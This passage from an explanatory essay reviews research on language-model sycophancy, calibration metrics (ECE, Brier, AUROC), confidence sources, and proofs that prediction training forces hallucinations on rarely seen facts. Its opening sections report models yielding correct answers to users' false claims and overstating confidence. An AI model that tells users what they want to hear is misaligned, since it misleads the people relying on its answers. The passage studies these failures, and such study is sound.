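(With two options, confidence in the chosen one is never below 0.50.) Gemma's confidence did matter, again with something like a sharp threshold, but the threshold was much too high. Averaged over all levels of accuracy, contrary advice moved Gemma's confidence about 2.6 times as far as it should have, while advice that agreed with Gemma had about the right effect. Gemma also changed its answer less often when its first answer was visible (13% of trials) than when it was hidden (33%), although showing the answer added no new evidence about the city.

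Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested whether a wish to please explains sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of the truth. They gave four frontier models questions with a false claim attached and varied the claim's source. A claim from an expert or a reference work swayed the models more than the same claim from the user. In another test, they told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases.

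If the models had been telling the user one thing while holding to another, a private grader should have made a difference. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the models mostly give the user's claim too much weight as evidence. I think this is right about what happens during the conversation, but it explains less about where the habit came from. People who learned to agree with a strict parent may still agree when the parent is out of the room, and a model that learned to agree because human raters rewarded it might do the same.

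A model that defers less can also reject valid corrections. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%, but half of these suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong. When the same suggestions came from a trustworthy source, Opus 5 adopted 27% and Sonnet 5 adopted 98%. A model can therefore seem to have settled beliefs because it is bad at accepting corrections.

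Weak belief still explains part of the yielding. Huang and Zhang asked each model for its verdict on a moral story 21 times before applying any pressure. The effect of an opposing opinion was about 40 percentage points larger on stories where the model's verdicts were divided than on those where they were unanimous. But the opinion still moved Sonnet 5 by 17.5 points on unanimous stories, and it didn't move Opus 5 even on divided ones. Moral stories don't have known answers in the way capitals do, but Lee found something similar on factual questions. Even when it could write a full reply, Qwen3-4B gave up 11% of the correct answers to which it had assigned a probability of at least 90%.

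The network may still store the correct answer when this happens. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier work that traced agreement with users to the network's late layers, where it overrode facts the model had learned. The trouble with probes makes it hard to be confident that those facts remain stored.

Kumaran and colleagues also tested a model on a very easy question, which of two numbers is even. In some trials they replaced the model's first answer with the wrong one, as if the model had given it. The model dropped these wrong answers 74.5% of the time and its own, correct answers 8.8% of the time. These averages include trials with contrary advice. A model that always stood by its apparent first answer would have kept both kinds, while one that treated the question as completely settled would have dropped every wrong answer and kept every right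 one.

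## What can calibration and confidence scores show?

A model's reaction to a challenge depends too much on the challenge's wording to be a good measure of its confidence. A more direct test is to measure the model's calibration, which is how closely its confidence matches its results. The statistician A. P. Dawid explained the idea in 1982 with the example of a weather forecaster, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) borrows for language models. If the forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days forecast to have a 70% chance of rain.

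### Scoring a set of answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and reports a confidence of 60%, 80% or 100% in each answer, with these invented results:

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 14 | 70% | 10 points |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points |
| 100% | 50 | 49 | 98% | 2 points |

A reliability diagram plots each group's accuracy against its confidence. If the model were perfectly calibrated, all the points would lie on the diagonal. Here the 60% group lies above it, because the model was underconfident, and the other two lie below it.

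The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE, which is the average gap weighted by the number of answers in each group:

0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.06.

Real models produce many different confidence scores, so researchers sort them into bins, often ten of equal width. The ECE depends partly on the choice of bins. A bin that runs from 90% to 100% also groups answers scored at 100% with answers scored at only 91%.

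A low ECE doesn't make the confidence useful. In the table, 84 of the 100 answers are correct, so a model that reported 84% for each would have an ECE of 0, but nobody could use its confidence to decide which answers to check.

The Brier score takes this into account. For each answer, it squares the difference between the confidence p and the result y, where y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The score is the average of these squares, and lower is better. The answers in the table score 0.12, while reporting 84% every time would score 0.134. The Brier score also rewards honesty. If an answer has a chance q of being correct, the expected penalty for reporting p is

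(p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is lowest when p equals q.

The logarithmic score gives a penalty of −ln p for a correct answer and −ln(1 − p) for a wrong one. This is cross-entropy loss again, applied to whether the answer is right instead of to the next token. For the one wrong answer in the 100% group, the Brier penalty is 1, but the logarithmic penalty is infinite, and so is the average for the whole table. If the model had reported 98% for that group, the Brier score would still be about 0.12, but the logarithmic score would fall to 0.37.

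Researchers also measure how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones, regardless of the exact scores. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 if confidence carries no information and 1 if every correct answer ranks above every wrong one. For the answers in the table, it is 0.76.

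### Four sources of confidence

To compute these scores, researchers need a number for each answer. They can use the answer's probability, which is easiest with multiple-choice questions, or the three methods that Keeling and Street discuss: stated confidence (a percentage or a phrase such as "very high"), agreement between repeated answers, and P(True), the probability the model gives to "True" when judging its own answer.

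Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, compared several confidence measures on 99 trivia questions. Stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5. Agreement with three further samples did worse, at 0.765 and 0.790, because the models often repeated their mistakes. All three extra samples repeated the wrong answer for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight. Repeated samples from one model aren't independent, so their agreement adds less evidence than it seems to.

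The wording of the request also mattered. Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and asked the models for their confidence again using equivalent prompts, including one that asked for the chance that the answer was wrong. Depending on the model and prompt, confidence crossed the 80% threshold for between 4% and 9% of the answers. The whole study included only 17 wrong answers, so its comparisons are rough, but the unanimous mistakes show that agreement can't prove an answer correct.

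Other researchers have found stated confidence much less useful. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report nearly the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) found that four families of open models were more confident in fabrications than in correct answers, with an AUROC between 0.28 and 0.36.

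*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) offers a possible explanation. The components inside the model that produced its stated confidence responded to the answer it had committed to, but largely not to whether that answer was correct. These results are hard to combine with those of Meyer and colleagues, who tested different models on a different mix of questions. Stated confidence can carry information about correctness, but anyone who wants to rely on it has to test the particular model.

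*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) notes that models which say they don't know almost always report a confidence near zero, so the score adds little when a model declines to answer. The problem is that models from several families consistently reported high confidence in their wrong answers.

### What post-training does to calibration

The best-known example of post-training harming calibration is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. OpenAI's histograms for multiple-choice questions, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, show that the pretrained model was well calibrated but that its probabilities matched its accuracy much less closely after reinforcement learning.

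GPT-4 was still much better calibrated than GPT-3.5. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), GPT-4 was right on 93% of the medical licensing questions where it gave its answers an average probability of 0.96. GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time when it gave its answers a similar probability.

Post-training has continued to harm calibration in later models. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of six open models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points but also raised the ECE by 0.131. Adding the usual chat format raised it by another 0.027. For Gemma 3 27B, the ECE rose from 0.10 in the pretrained version to 0.25 in the tuned version with the chat format.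 This is roughly what we would expect from Wagner and Abend's account of a model trained to give the best answer.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested whether models are biased towards their own answers. They showed a model the same answer either as its own earlier reply or as part of the user's message, then asked how confident it was. On average, the six models were more confident when the answer was presented as their own, by 15.8 points when the researchers measured P(True), 18.1 points when they asked for a percentage, and 26.8 points when they asked for a phrase. For GPT-5.2, the differences were 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points.

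The design makes the bias hard to interpret. The researchers presented all four options in turn as the model's own answer, so at least three of the four were answers it hadn't chosen. A model might reasonably treat having given an answer as evidence that the answer is correct, but here the researchers had fabricated that evidence. The total confidence is harder to justify. Only one of the four options can be correct, so the model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. When the options appeared as the model's own answers, the average total was between about 198% and 315%, depending on how the researchers asked. When they appeared as the user's, it was still between about 135% and 243%.

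A practical remedy is therefore to present the model's answer as the user's before asking the model how confident it is. This reduced the ECE in nearly every test without changing the model itself.

### Certainty without miscalibration

A model can be calibrated without leaving any room for doubt. If it assigns a probability of 1 to each of 1,000 answers and all of them are correct, its confidence and accuracy match exactly. Its ECE, Brier score and logarithmic score are all 0, the best possible.

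Reporting less than 1 for those answers would make its calibration worse. A model that is always right but reports 98% confidence is underconfident by two percentage points. So calibration doesn't support the idea that a model ought to doubt every answer, including "Paris". It doesn't support premise 3 either, because a softmax probability of 0.9999999 for answers that are always right misses perfect calibration by only one part in ten million.

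Calibration also describes groups of answers, so it can't show whether any one answer is true. Suppose a model gives 98% confidence to each of 50 answers, and 49 are correct. The model is perfectly calibrated at that level, because its confidence matches the share of correct answers. But it doesn't follow that each answer has a 2% chance of being false, because if the questions have known answers, each answer is already either true or false.

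The result also depends on which questions share a group. Imagine a model that is 95% confident in each of 100 answers about capital cities and 100 about the lengths of rivers. If it gets every capital right and 90 of the rivers, it is right 95% of the time overall and perfectly calibrated. Yet it is underconfident about the capitals and overconfident about the rivers. Someone who wants to know about "Paris" would learn more from the results for capitals alone. (In their theorem on errors, Kalai and colleagues need only a weak form of calibration, which compares averages at a single threshold.)

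### Forecasts and open problems

Several prominent reports of overconfidence concern questions that had no known answer when the model responded. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduced KalshiBench, a set of 300 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Kalshi. The outcomes became known only after the training data of the five models tested ended. At confidence above 90%, the models were wrong between 14.7% of the time (DeepSeek-V3.2) and 32.4% of the time (Qwen3-235B), with Claude Opus 4.5 at 20.8% and GPT-5.2 at 27.7%.

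Nel also reports an accuracy of 33.7% for GPT-5.2 in the 90–100% group, but this seems to be a mistake. The prompt asked for the probability that the outcome would be "yes". GPT-5.2 predicted "no" 231 times but gave only one number below 50, so it was evidently giving its confidence in its own prediction instead. The 33.7% is the share of questions in that group whose outcome was "yes", not the model's accuracy. More than a quarter of the predictions in the group were wrong, which is a high error rate for over 90% confidence but much lower than the two thirds Nel's figure implies.

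*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) uses a forecasting task with adjustable difficulty, called LifeEval. A model is given an American's sex and an age the person has already reached, and predicts their age at death. It then estimates the probability that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The real probability comes from government life tables.

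When a guess had to be within one year to count as correct, the average confidence of 11 models was 34.2%, but the real probability of being correct was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, average confidence was 80.5% and the real probability was 92.0%. The models were overconfident on the hardest version and underconfident on the easiest, a pattern psychologists have long known in people as the hard–easy effect. The simplest explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it changes less than accuracy does as questions get harder.

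The average also combines models that differed greatly. Across all versions of the task, the five reasoning models reported an average confidence of 53.5% and had a real probability of 54.2%, while the six ordinary chat models reported 66.5% and had 52.8%. Memory may have helped some reasoning models, because Michael and colleagues found clear use of specific life-table values in about 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The hard–easy effect remained when they left out all responses with signs of such use.

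Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, found a far larger gap in research mathematics. They had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and state its chance of success on each. After removing problems that were already solved or badly stated, they had 87 left. The model worked on them until September 1, 2026, about three weeks after making its forecasts:

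| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated chance | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The model's average stated chance of success was 0.617, but it solved 9 of the 87 problems (0.103). Weighting the gaps in the table gives an ECE of 0.513. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 the model would have scored by saying 50% every time. Its ranking of the problems was more useful, with an AUROC of 0.714. The 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher included 4 of the 9 it solved.

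The way the model chose the problems probably made the gap larger. Its estimates must contain some error, and a list of problems with high estimates will tend to include those where it was too optimistic. At the end, 75 of the problems were still open. The model had made only partial progress on these and didn't claim to have solved them, so most of its failures weren't false answers. A computer has checked the proofs of the nine solutions, although a few of these proofs assume some geometric facts. The study is therefore strong evidence that this model overestimated what it could prove, but not evidence about how often it is wrong when it gives a settled answer.

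### When the answer exists but the model can't know it

A question can have a known answer that the model cannot find out. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions, some designed to be unknowable. One was about the colour of a kiosk on a particular street corner in Madrid on April 1, 2026. Others were about the result of a long calculation, the final position of an object, or a particular word in a well-known book. The prompt defined a confidence score of 100 as "completely certain" and 25 as a random guess among the four options.

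Guessing at random and reporting 25% confidence would give an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367, even though it answered 55.3% of the questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

On the unknowable questions, the models usually reported only 25% confidence, and the better ones guessed correctly more often than that. So at least some models can mark answers they can't know as guesses. This matters for the argument about certainty because, if every answer were a guess of the same kind, there would be no reason for a model's confidence to be lower for the Madrid kiosk than for an easy calculation.

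ffrench-Constant and colleagues also conclude that accuracy and calibration are different abilities, because Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate model at 82.7% but Claude Opus 4.6 was better calibrated. That example is weaker than it sounds. The two Brier scores are equal to three decimal places, and the difference in their ECEs, 0.086 against 0.069, is within the variation between runs. Claude Opus 4.5 is a better example. It had nearly the same accuracy as GPT-5 Low, about 75%, but an ECE of 0.141 against 0.078.

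### Near-certain answers to settled questions

For the argument about certainty, the most important evidence is how often models are right about settled questions when they report 100%, or very nearly. Michael and colleagues used several tests with known answers alongside LifeEval. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked models 41 questions about a set of invented financial documents, three times each. These are some of their results:

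| Questions | Model | Average stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,503 true-or-false trivia questions | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.35% | 84.9% |
| 86 law-school logic puzzles | DeepSeek-R1 | 99.72% | 95.35% |
| Financial documents, all 123 answers | GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| Financial documents, 97 answers at 90% or more | Claude Fable 5 | 94.5% | 94.8% |
| 995 science trivia questions | GPT-o3 | 82.65% | 98.09% |

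Gemini 2.5 Pro, in the first row, is the clearest case of a model being nearly certain but wrong. Its average confidence was 99.35%, yet it got about 378 of the questions wrong. Even if it had been 100% confident in every right answer, its average confidence in the wrong ones would still have been about 96%. DeepSeek-R1 did much better on the logic puzzles, but four of its 86 answers were wrong at an average confidence of nearly 100%.

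Some of the failures in the first row may be due to the questions. Models from four companies scored between 83% and 86% on this set, which could mean that some official answers are wrong or debatable, or that the models share the same mistakes. These results are for yes-or-no trivia without a source to consult, so they don't show how often a model is wrong about well-known facts such as the capital of France.

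On easier questions, the models usually erred in the other direction. All but one of the 11 models were underconfident on the science trivia, and GPT-o3 was right 98% of the time while reporting about 83% confidence. This is evidence against the claim that a model's stated confidence understates its doubts.

Token probabilities of 1 are also common on such questions. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that GPT-4o Mini returned a raw probability of 1.0 for its answer on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o did so on 22.7%. Presumably the gaps between logits were so large that the probabilities rounded to 1. The smaller model reached 1 twice as often, which is a good reason not to treat the number as a measure of knowledge. The probabilities were a good guide to accuracy only after they were transformed and recalibrated.

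### How many correct answers would be enough?

Suppose a model claimed certainty and made no mistakes at all on a test. This would still leave room for a small error rate. If the true error rate is e, the chance of getting n independent questions right is (1 − e)ⁿ. Statisticians find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result by setting this chance to 5%:

(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05, so e ≈ 3/n.

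The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The calculation, known as the rule of three, gives a 95% upper bound on the error rate. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise conclude from a run of successful operations that a technique carries no risk. It credits the rule to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, "If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?"

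| Correct answers without an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001%, or one in a million |

A model with an accuracy of 0.9999 has about a 90% chance of getting 1,000 questions right in a row, so a test of that size can hardly distinguish it from a model that never errs. A perfect result on 30,000 questions would be good evidence against an accuracy of 0.9999, but not against 0.999999. A perfect result on a test of any length is compatible with some error rate above 0.

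This limit applies to anything tested by counting mistakes, including people. Nobody has answered three million independent questions about capital cities without a mistake. If empirical certainty required a test that ruled out every error rate above zero, no person, atlas or calculator would have it.

The questions need to be independent. Sánchez's 123 answers came from only 41 questions, so they provide less evidence than answers to 123 separate questions would. If a model correctly named the capital of France 3,000 times, that would support an upper bound of one in a thousand on its error rate for that question in those conditions, but no bound for other capitals. Different models' errors aren't fully independent either. Sánchez found that models from six companies tended to fail on the same questions, so a second model's agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if their errors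 were unrelated.

The bound also uses only the test results, but people usually know more. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, recommend using a Bayesian calculation to combine a result of zero errors with whatever information was available beforehand. For example, someone who knows that one fact appears consistently in thousands of reliable documents and another appears only once has reason to expect fewer errors about the first. Ten correct answers about each would give the same bound by the rule of three, but a reasonable estimate of the error rate would be lower for the first fact.

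### Wrong answer keys

A test can't measure an error rate much smaller than the error rate of its answer key. If 1% of the official answers are wrong, a model that is always right will appear to be wrong about 1% of the time. If it reports 100% confidence in every answer, it will also appear overconfident.

Meyer and colleagues checked every apparent mistake in their trivia test by hand and found that more than a third of DeepSeek's were errors in the test or its scoring. In one case, the official answer was that the tennis player Jimmy Connors won ten Grand Slam titles, but a model had correctly said eight. In other cases, the scoring software rejected a correct name because of its wording. After the corrections and the removal of one disputed question, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 86% to 90.9%, and Claude's from 88% to 91.9%.

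Using another model as the judge doesn't solve the problem. In a second experiment, Meyer and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 compare 100 biographical claims with Wikipedia articles. It marked 20 as contradicted, but the researchers found that 15 of those labels were wrong.

Sánchez's scoring software had a similar problem. It could mark "$8.4M" wrong if the official answer was "$8.4 million". Accepting equivalent forms changed 46 answers from wrong to correct across the whole study. Two of the 41 questions also contradicted their source documents. GPT-5.6 Sol's real accuracy may therefore be higher than 82.9%. Sánchez also checked a sample of 25 answers that the software had accepted and found no mistakes, but noted that up to roughly 13% of such answers could still be wrong. The rule of three gives a similar bound of 12%.

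These corrections probably matter most for the questions that models answer most accurately. A few errors in the answer key make little difference when a model is wrong 30% of the time, but they could account for most of its apparent mistakes when it is wrong once in a thousand questions. A person has to look up each one to find out.

### Calibration on a new kind of question

A model that is well calibrated on one kind of question may not be on another. When Claude Fable 5 was at least 90% confident in its answers about financial documents, its confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), the same model had to work out which of three pieces of writing came from writers of different ages. It was right 94% of the time but reported an average confidence of only 67%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 76% of the time and reported an average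 confidence of 87%. Three of the other four models did no better than chance, with average confidence between 73% and 88%.

The test used only three pieces of writing, so its figures may not hold for others. But a user who had learned from the financial documents to trust Fable 5's confidence would have rejected many correct answers about the authors, and a user who trusted the other models in the same way would have accepted guesses. Someone has to test a model on capital cities, with the wording and settings users will have, before anyone reads its 99% as a 1% risk of error on that subject.

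## Does prediction training force errors on questions with known answers?

No test can show that a model's error rate on capital cities is exactly zero, but a mathematical proof could show that it must be above zero. Some writers believe such a proof exists. If it covered every kind of question, it would considerably strengthen premise 5, because even "Paris" would come from a process that must sometimes go wrong.

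Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) proved a theorem of this kind for some *hallucinations*, which are plausible but false statements. Their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, shows that prediction training pushes models towards a minimum error rate on facts that follow no pattern and that the training text rarely repeats, such as the birthdays of little-known people. The theorem sets no minimum for questions about capital cities.

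### From writing text to judging it

The proof connects writing text without errors to judging whether a text contains an error. Any language model can be used to make these judgments, and its error rate in judging text sets a lower limit on its error rate in writing it.

Each text in a finite set of plausible texts is either valid or an error. V is the set of valid texts, E is the set of errors, and |V| and |E| are their sizes. The training text comes from a source that contains no errors, so false sentences in the training data can't explain the result. The model gives each text x a probability p̂(x), and its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to the texts in E.

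In the judging task, which Kalai and colleagues call Is-It-Valid, half of the examples are valid texts drawn from the training source and half are errors picked at random. Nobody asks the model for a verdict. Instead, a text counts as "valid" if p̂(x) is above 1/|E| and as an "error" otherwise. The share of wrong verdicts is err_iiv, and the theorem is

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to all texts above the 1/|E| threshold and the total the training source gives to those texts.

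The proof starts with errors that get the verdict "valid". The model gives each one a probability above 1/|E|, but each makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the judging task, so the model produces it at least twice as often as it comes up there. The valid texts that get the verdict "error" make up some share b of the training source, and therefore b/2 of the judging task. The model must give at least b − δ of its probability to texts below the threshold. Valid texts can take up at most |V|/|E| of this, because there are at most |V| of them and none has a probability above 1/|E|. The rest, which is at least b − δ − |V|/|E|, goes to errors.

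### A thousand birthdays

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the plausible texts are statements that each give a birthday for one of 1,000 people. If we ignore leap years, each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V| is 1,000 and |E| is 364,000. The source mentions everyone equally often. The model has learned 800 of the birthdays and has no information about the other 200.

A model that imitates the source as well as it can will give a probability of 0.001 to each of the 800 birthdays it knows. It will spread the remaining 0.2 evenly over the 73,000 possible statements about the other 200 people. Each of these gets 1 in 365,000, just below the threshold of 1 in 364,000, so they all get the verdict "error". That is wrong for the 200 true ones, which make up 10% of the judging task. The model and the source both give the known birthdays a total of 0.8, so δ is 0 and

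err ≥ 2 × 0.1 − 1/364 − 0 ≈ 0.197.

The model's actual error rate is 0.2 × 364/365, or about 0.199, so the bound is very close here.

### What δ measures

A different model could know the same 800 birthdays, never say anything about the other 200 people, and so make no errors. It would judge answers no better, since err_iiv would still be 0.1. But it would give the known birthdays a total probability of 1 where the source gives them 0.8. That makes δ 0.2, so the right side of the formula drops just below zero and the theorem no longer requires any errors.

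| Model | δ | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Imitates the source and guesses the unknown birthdays | 0 | 19.9% |
| States only the birthdays it knows | 0.2 | 0% |
| Gives all 365,000 statements the same probability | 0 | 99.7% |

Kalai and colleagues call δ a measure of miscalibration, but it differs from the usual meaning of calibration, which is that confidence matches accuracy. The model in the second row would be calibrated in the usual sense if it reported 100% confidence in everything it states, yet it has the largest δ in the table. The model in the last row has no knowledge of the facts and has a δ of 0. The theorem therefore implies that a model must make errors if it produces statements about unfamiliar people as often as its training text does, but not that an honest model must make errors.

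Pretraining pushes a model to do that. Suppose the training program multiplied the probabilities of all the texts above the threshold by some factor and rescaled the rest to keep the total at 1. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the rate at which the cross-entropy loss would start to change as the factor moved away from 1. If δ isn't zero, slightly raising or lowering the factor reduces the loss, and training tends to move the model in that direction. The silent model's loss is infinite because it gives zero probability to 200 statements that the source contains.

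Post-training can reward something other than imitation, so a finished chatbot doesn't have to keep δ small. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a well-trained chatbot should be poorly calibrated in their sense, because it should decline to answer where its training text would name a date.

### Facts that appear once

In the birthday example, we knew how many birthdays the model had never seen. Nobody knows that number for real training text, but a method that goes back to Alan Turing can estimate it. Suppose a text mentions birthdays 100 times, and 20 of those mentions are about people whose birthdays it gives only once. Then the chance that the next mention will be of somebody new is about 20%. A text in which many facts appear only once probably leaves out many others.

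Kalai and Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, used this estimate in 2024 to derive a minimum hallucination rate. The newer theorem adds questions and the option of answering "I don't know". It assumes that the correct answer to each question is random and unrelated to all the others. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples and s is the share of them that answer a question the training data answer only once. Here |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays.

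Kalai and colleagues summarise this by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This approximation is good only for very large amounts of text. With δ at 0, the formula gives a minimum error rate of 7.7% for a million training examples, 18.0% for 100 million and 19.3% for 10 billion. The rate also weights each question by how often it comes up in the training text, so a celebrity's birthday counts for more than a stranger's.

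The key step of the proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* concerns facts that the model has never seen. Nothing in training depends on the answers to questions about these facts, so one can imagine choosing the answers at random after training. No learning method could do better than chance on them. The proof doesn't depend on models getting wrong the facts they have seen once.

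The supplement also describes a learner that remembers every answer it has seen, even once, and picks evenly among the possible answers when it has seen none. Its δ is 0, and its error rate is almost exactly the minimum. All its errors are about facts missing from its training data. (A real network may well forget facts it has seen only once, which would add to its errors.)

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how the hallucination rate changes with the share of training records that appear only once. They used simple models that choose each item based only on the one before it, and trained each model on 10,000 film records listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As that share rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%. The rate stayed below the share because the models' miscalibration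 also rose, and the bound subtracts miscalibration from the share.

They then fine-tuned language models on short biographies and repeated some of the training examples. Repeating as little as 5% of them reduced hallucination by up to 40% without lowering accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight set-ups. The repetition made the models put more probability on facts they had learned well, a milder version of what the silent model does with its 800 birthdays.

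### Why capitals are different

Nearly every country's capital appears many times in the training text, so the share of capitals that appear only once is about zero. This makes the right side of the formula negative, so the formula doesn't imply any errors on these questions. Kalai and colleagues point out that models rarely get capitals wrong. They give Einstein's birthday as another fact that appears often enough for models to get it right.

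A model can make errors even when the bound doesn't require any. For example, models have been notorious for inventing references to books and articles, even though most references should appear more than once in the training data, because authors list their publications on web pages and CVs and other authors cite them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a worse way to store such details than a database.

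They give a clearer example of a poor model from the 1980s and 1990s, when a common type of language model chose each word based only on the previous two. Such a model can't determine whether "completely out of" should lead to "her mind" or "his mind", because the "she" or "he" is too far back. If the "she" and "he" versions are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however often they appear in its training data. A modern model handles this sentence easily, so the error came from the older model's design and not from prediction itself.

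The theorem also assumes error-free training text, so myths in real text add errors on top of the minimum.

The bound doesn't apply to arithmetic and other questions whose answers follow from rules, for a different reason, because there is a pattern to learn. Someone who has never seen 2.345754 and 8.754 together can still work out which is larger. The bound for birthdays depends on there being no such pattern.

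### Can a model avoid errors altogether?

A model that perfectly matched an error-free source would never produce an error. In the birthday example, it would give all 1,000 birthdays correctly. Kalai and colleagues note that this would take an impossibly large amount of training text. The case is still a useful test of premise 5, because the perfect model would also be a next-token predictor. The errors in the theorem come from missing information, and a better prediction method wouldn't remove them without that information.

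In the 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues describe a much simpler way to avoid errors, using a system made of a question-answer database and a calculator. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8, and it replies "I don't know" to anything it can't look up or calculate. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for pretrained models that developers haven't trained further.

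Lisikh would probably reply, correctly, that the database and calculator supply all the correct answers. The example shows that a system can produce text without ever producing falsehoods, but few people would want this system as a chatbot. It doesn't show whether a model could write freely about new subjects without ever making an error.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, argue that a model will almost certainly hallucinate if it is *innovative*, meaning that it gives any probability to statements that weren't in its training data. If there are at most K true statements and |U| unseen ones, an innovative model hallucinates with a probability of at least 1 − K/|U|, which is close to 1 when true statements are rare. Unlike the earlier bounds, this one doesn't require the model to be calibrated in any sense. Adding training data doesn't remove the problem as long as the model is still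 innovative.

The result depends heavily on an assumption that Das and Srivastava take from Kalai and Vempala, that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This doesn't hold in arithmetic, where the unseen statements "48,213 + 7 = 48,220" and "48,213 + 7 = 12" are not equally likely to be true. A calculator innovates constantly, since it can produce sums that nobody has ever written down, but it doesn't produce false ones.

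They also use an unusual definition of a fact, counting a statement as true if the source of the training text could have produced it. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it produced a true statement that Wikipedia doesn't contain. In their main experiment, simple models wrote imitation customer reviews, and judges decided whether each one could be a review. The share of new reviews closely tracked the share the judges rejected, but this test has little to do with factual truth.

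Another 2026 extension drops the assumption. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, allow the training data to make some unseen statements more plausible than others. They define a *frontier* of statements that the data support without settling. If each statement on the frontier has a probability γ of being true, the expected ratio of discoveries to hallucinations there is

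γ / (1 − γ).

A model makes one discovery per hallucination at γ = 0.5 and 99 discoveries per hallucination at γ = 0.99. Some errors remain at any value below 1, but they can become very rare.

Under this theory, facts that appear once in training also raise the number of true new statements a model can find. Uzunoglu and colleagues checked this by training models to propose chemical formulas for materials and changes to DNA sequences. In both fields, models trained on more of these facts made more discoveries. It's hard to say how much this matters for questions with known answers, since a discovery is by definition something the training text hadn't settled. The results do show that a statement not seen in training can still be true, a possibility the earlier bounds largely left out.

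### The argument from computability

A separate argument for inevitability has nothing to do with rare facts. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, start from the fact that a language model is a computer program, and use a method called diagonalisation. List all the models in one direction and all possible questions in the other, and write down every answer. Here is a small version with three models and three yes-or-no questions:

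| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Correct answer | no | yes | no |

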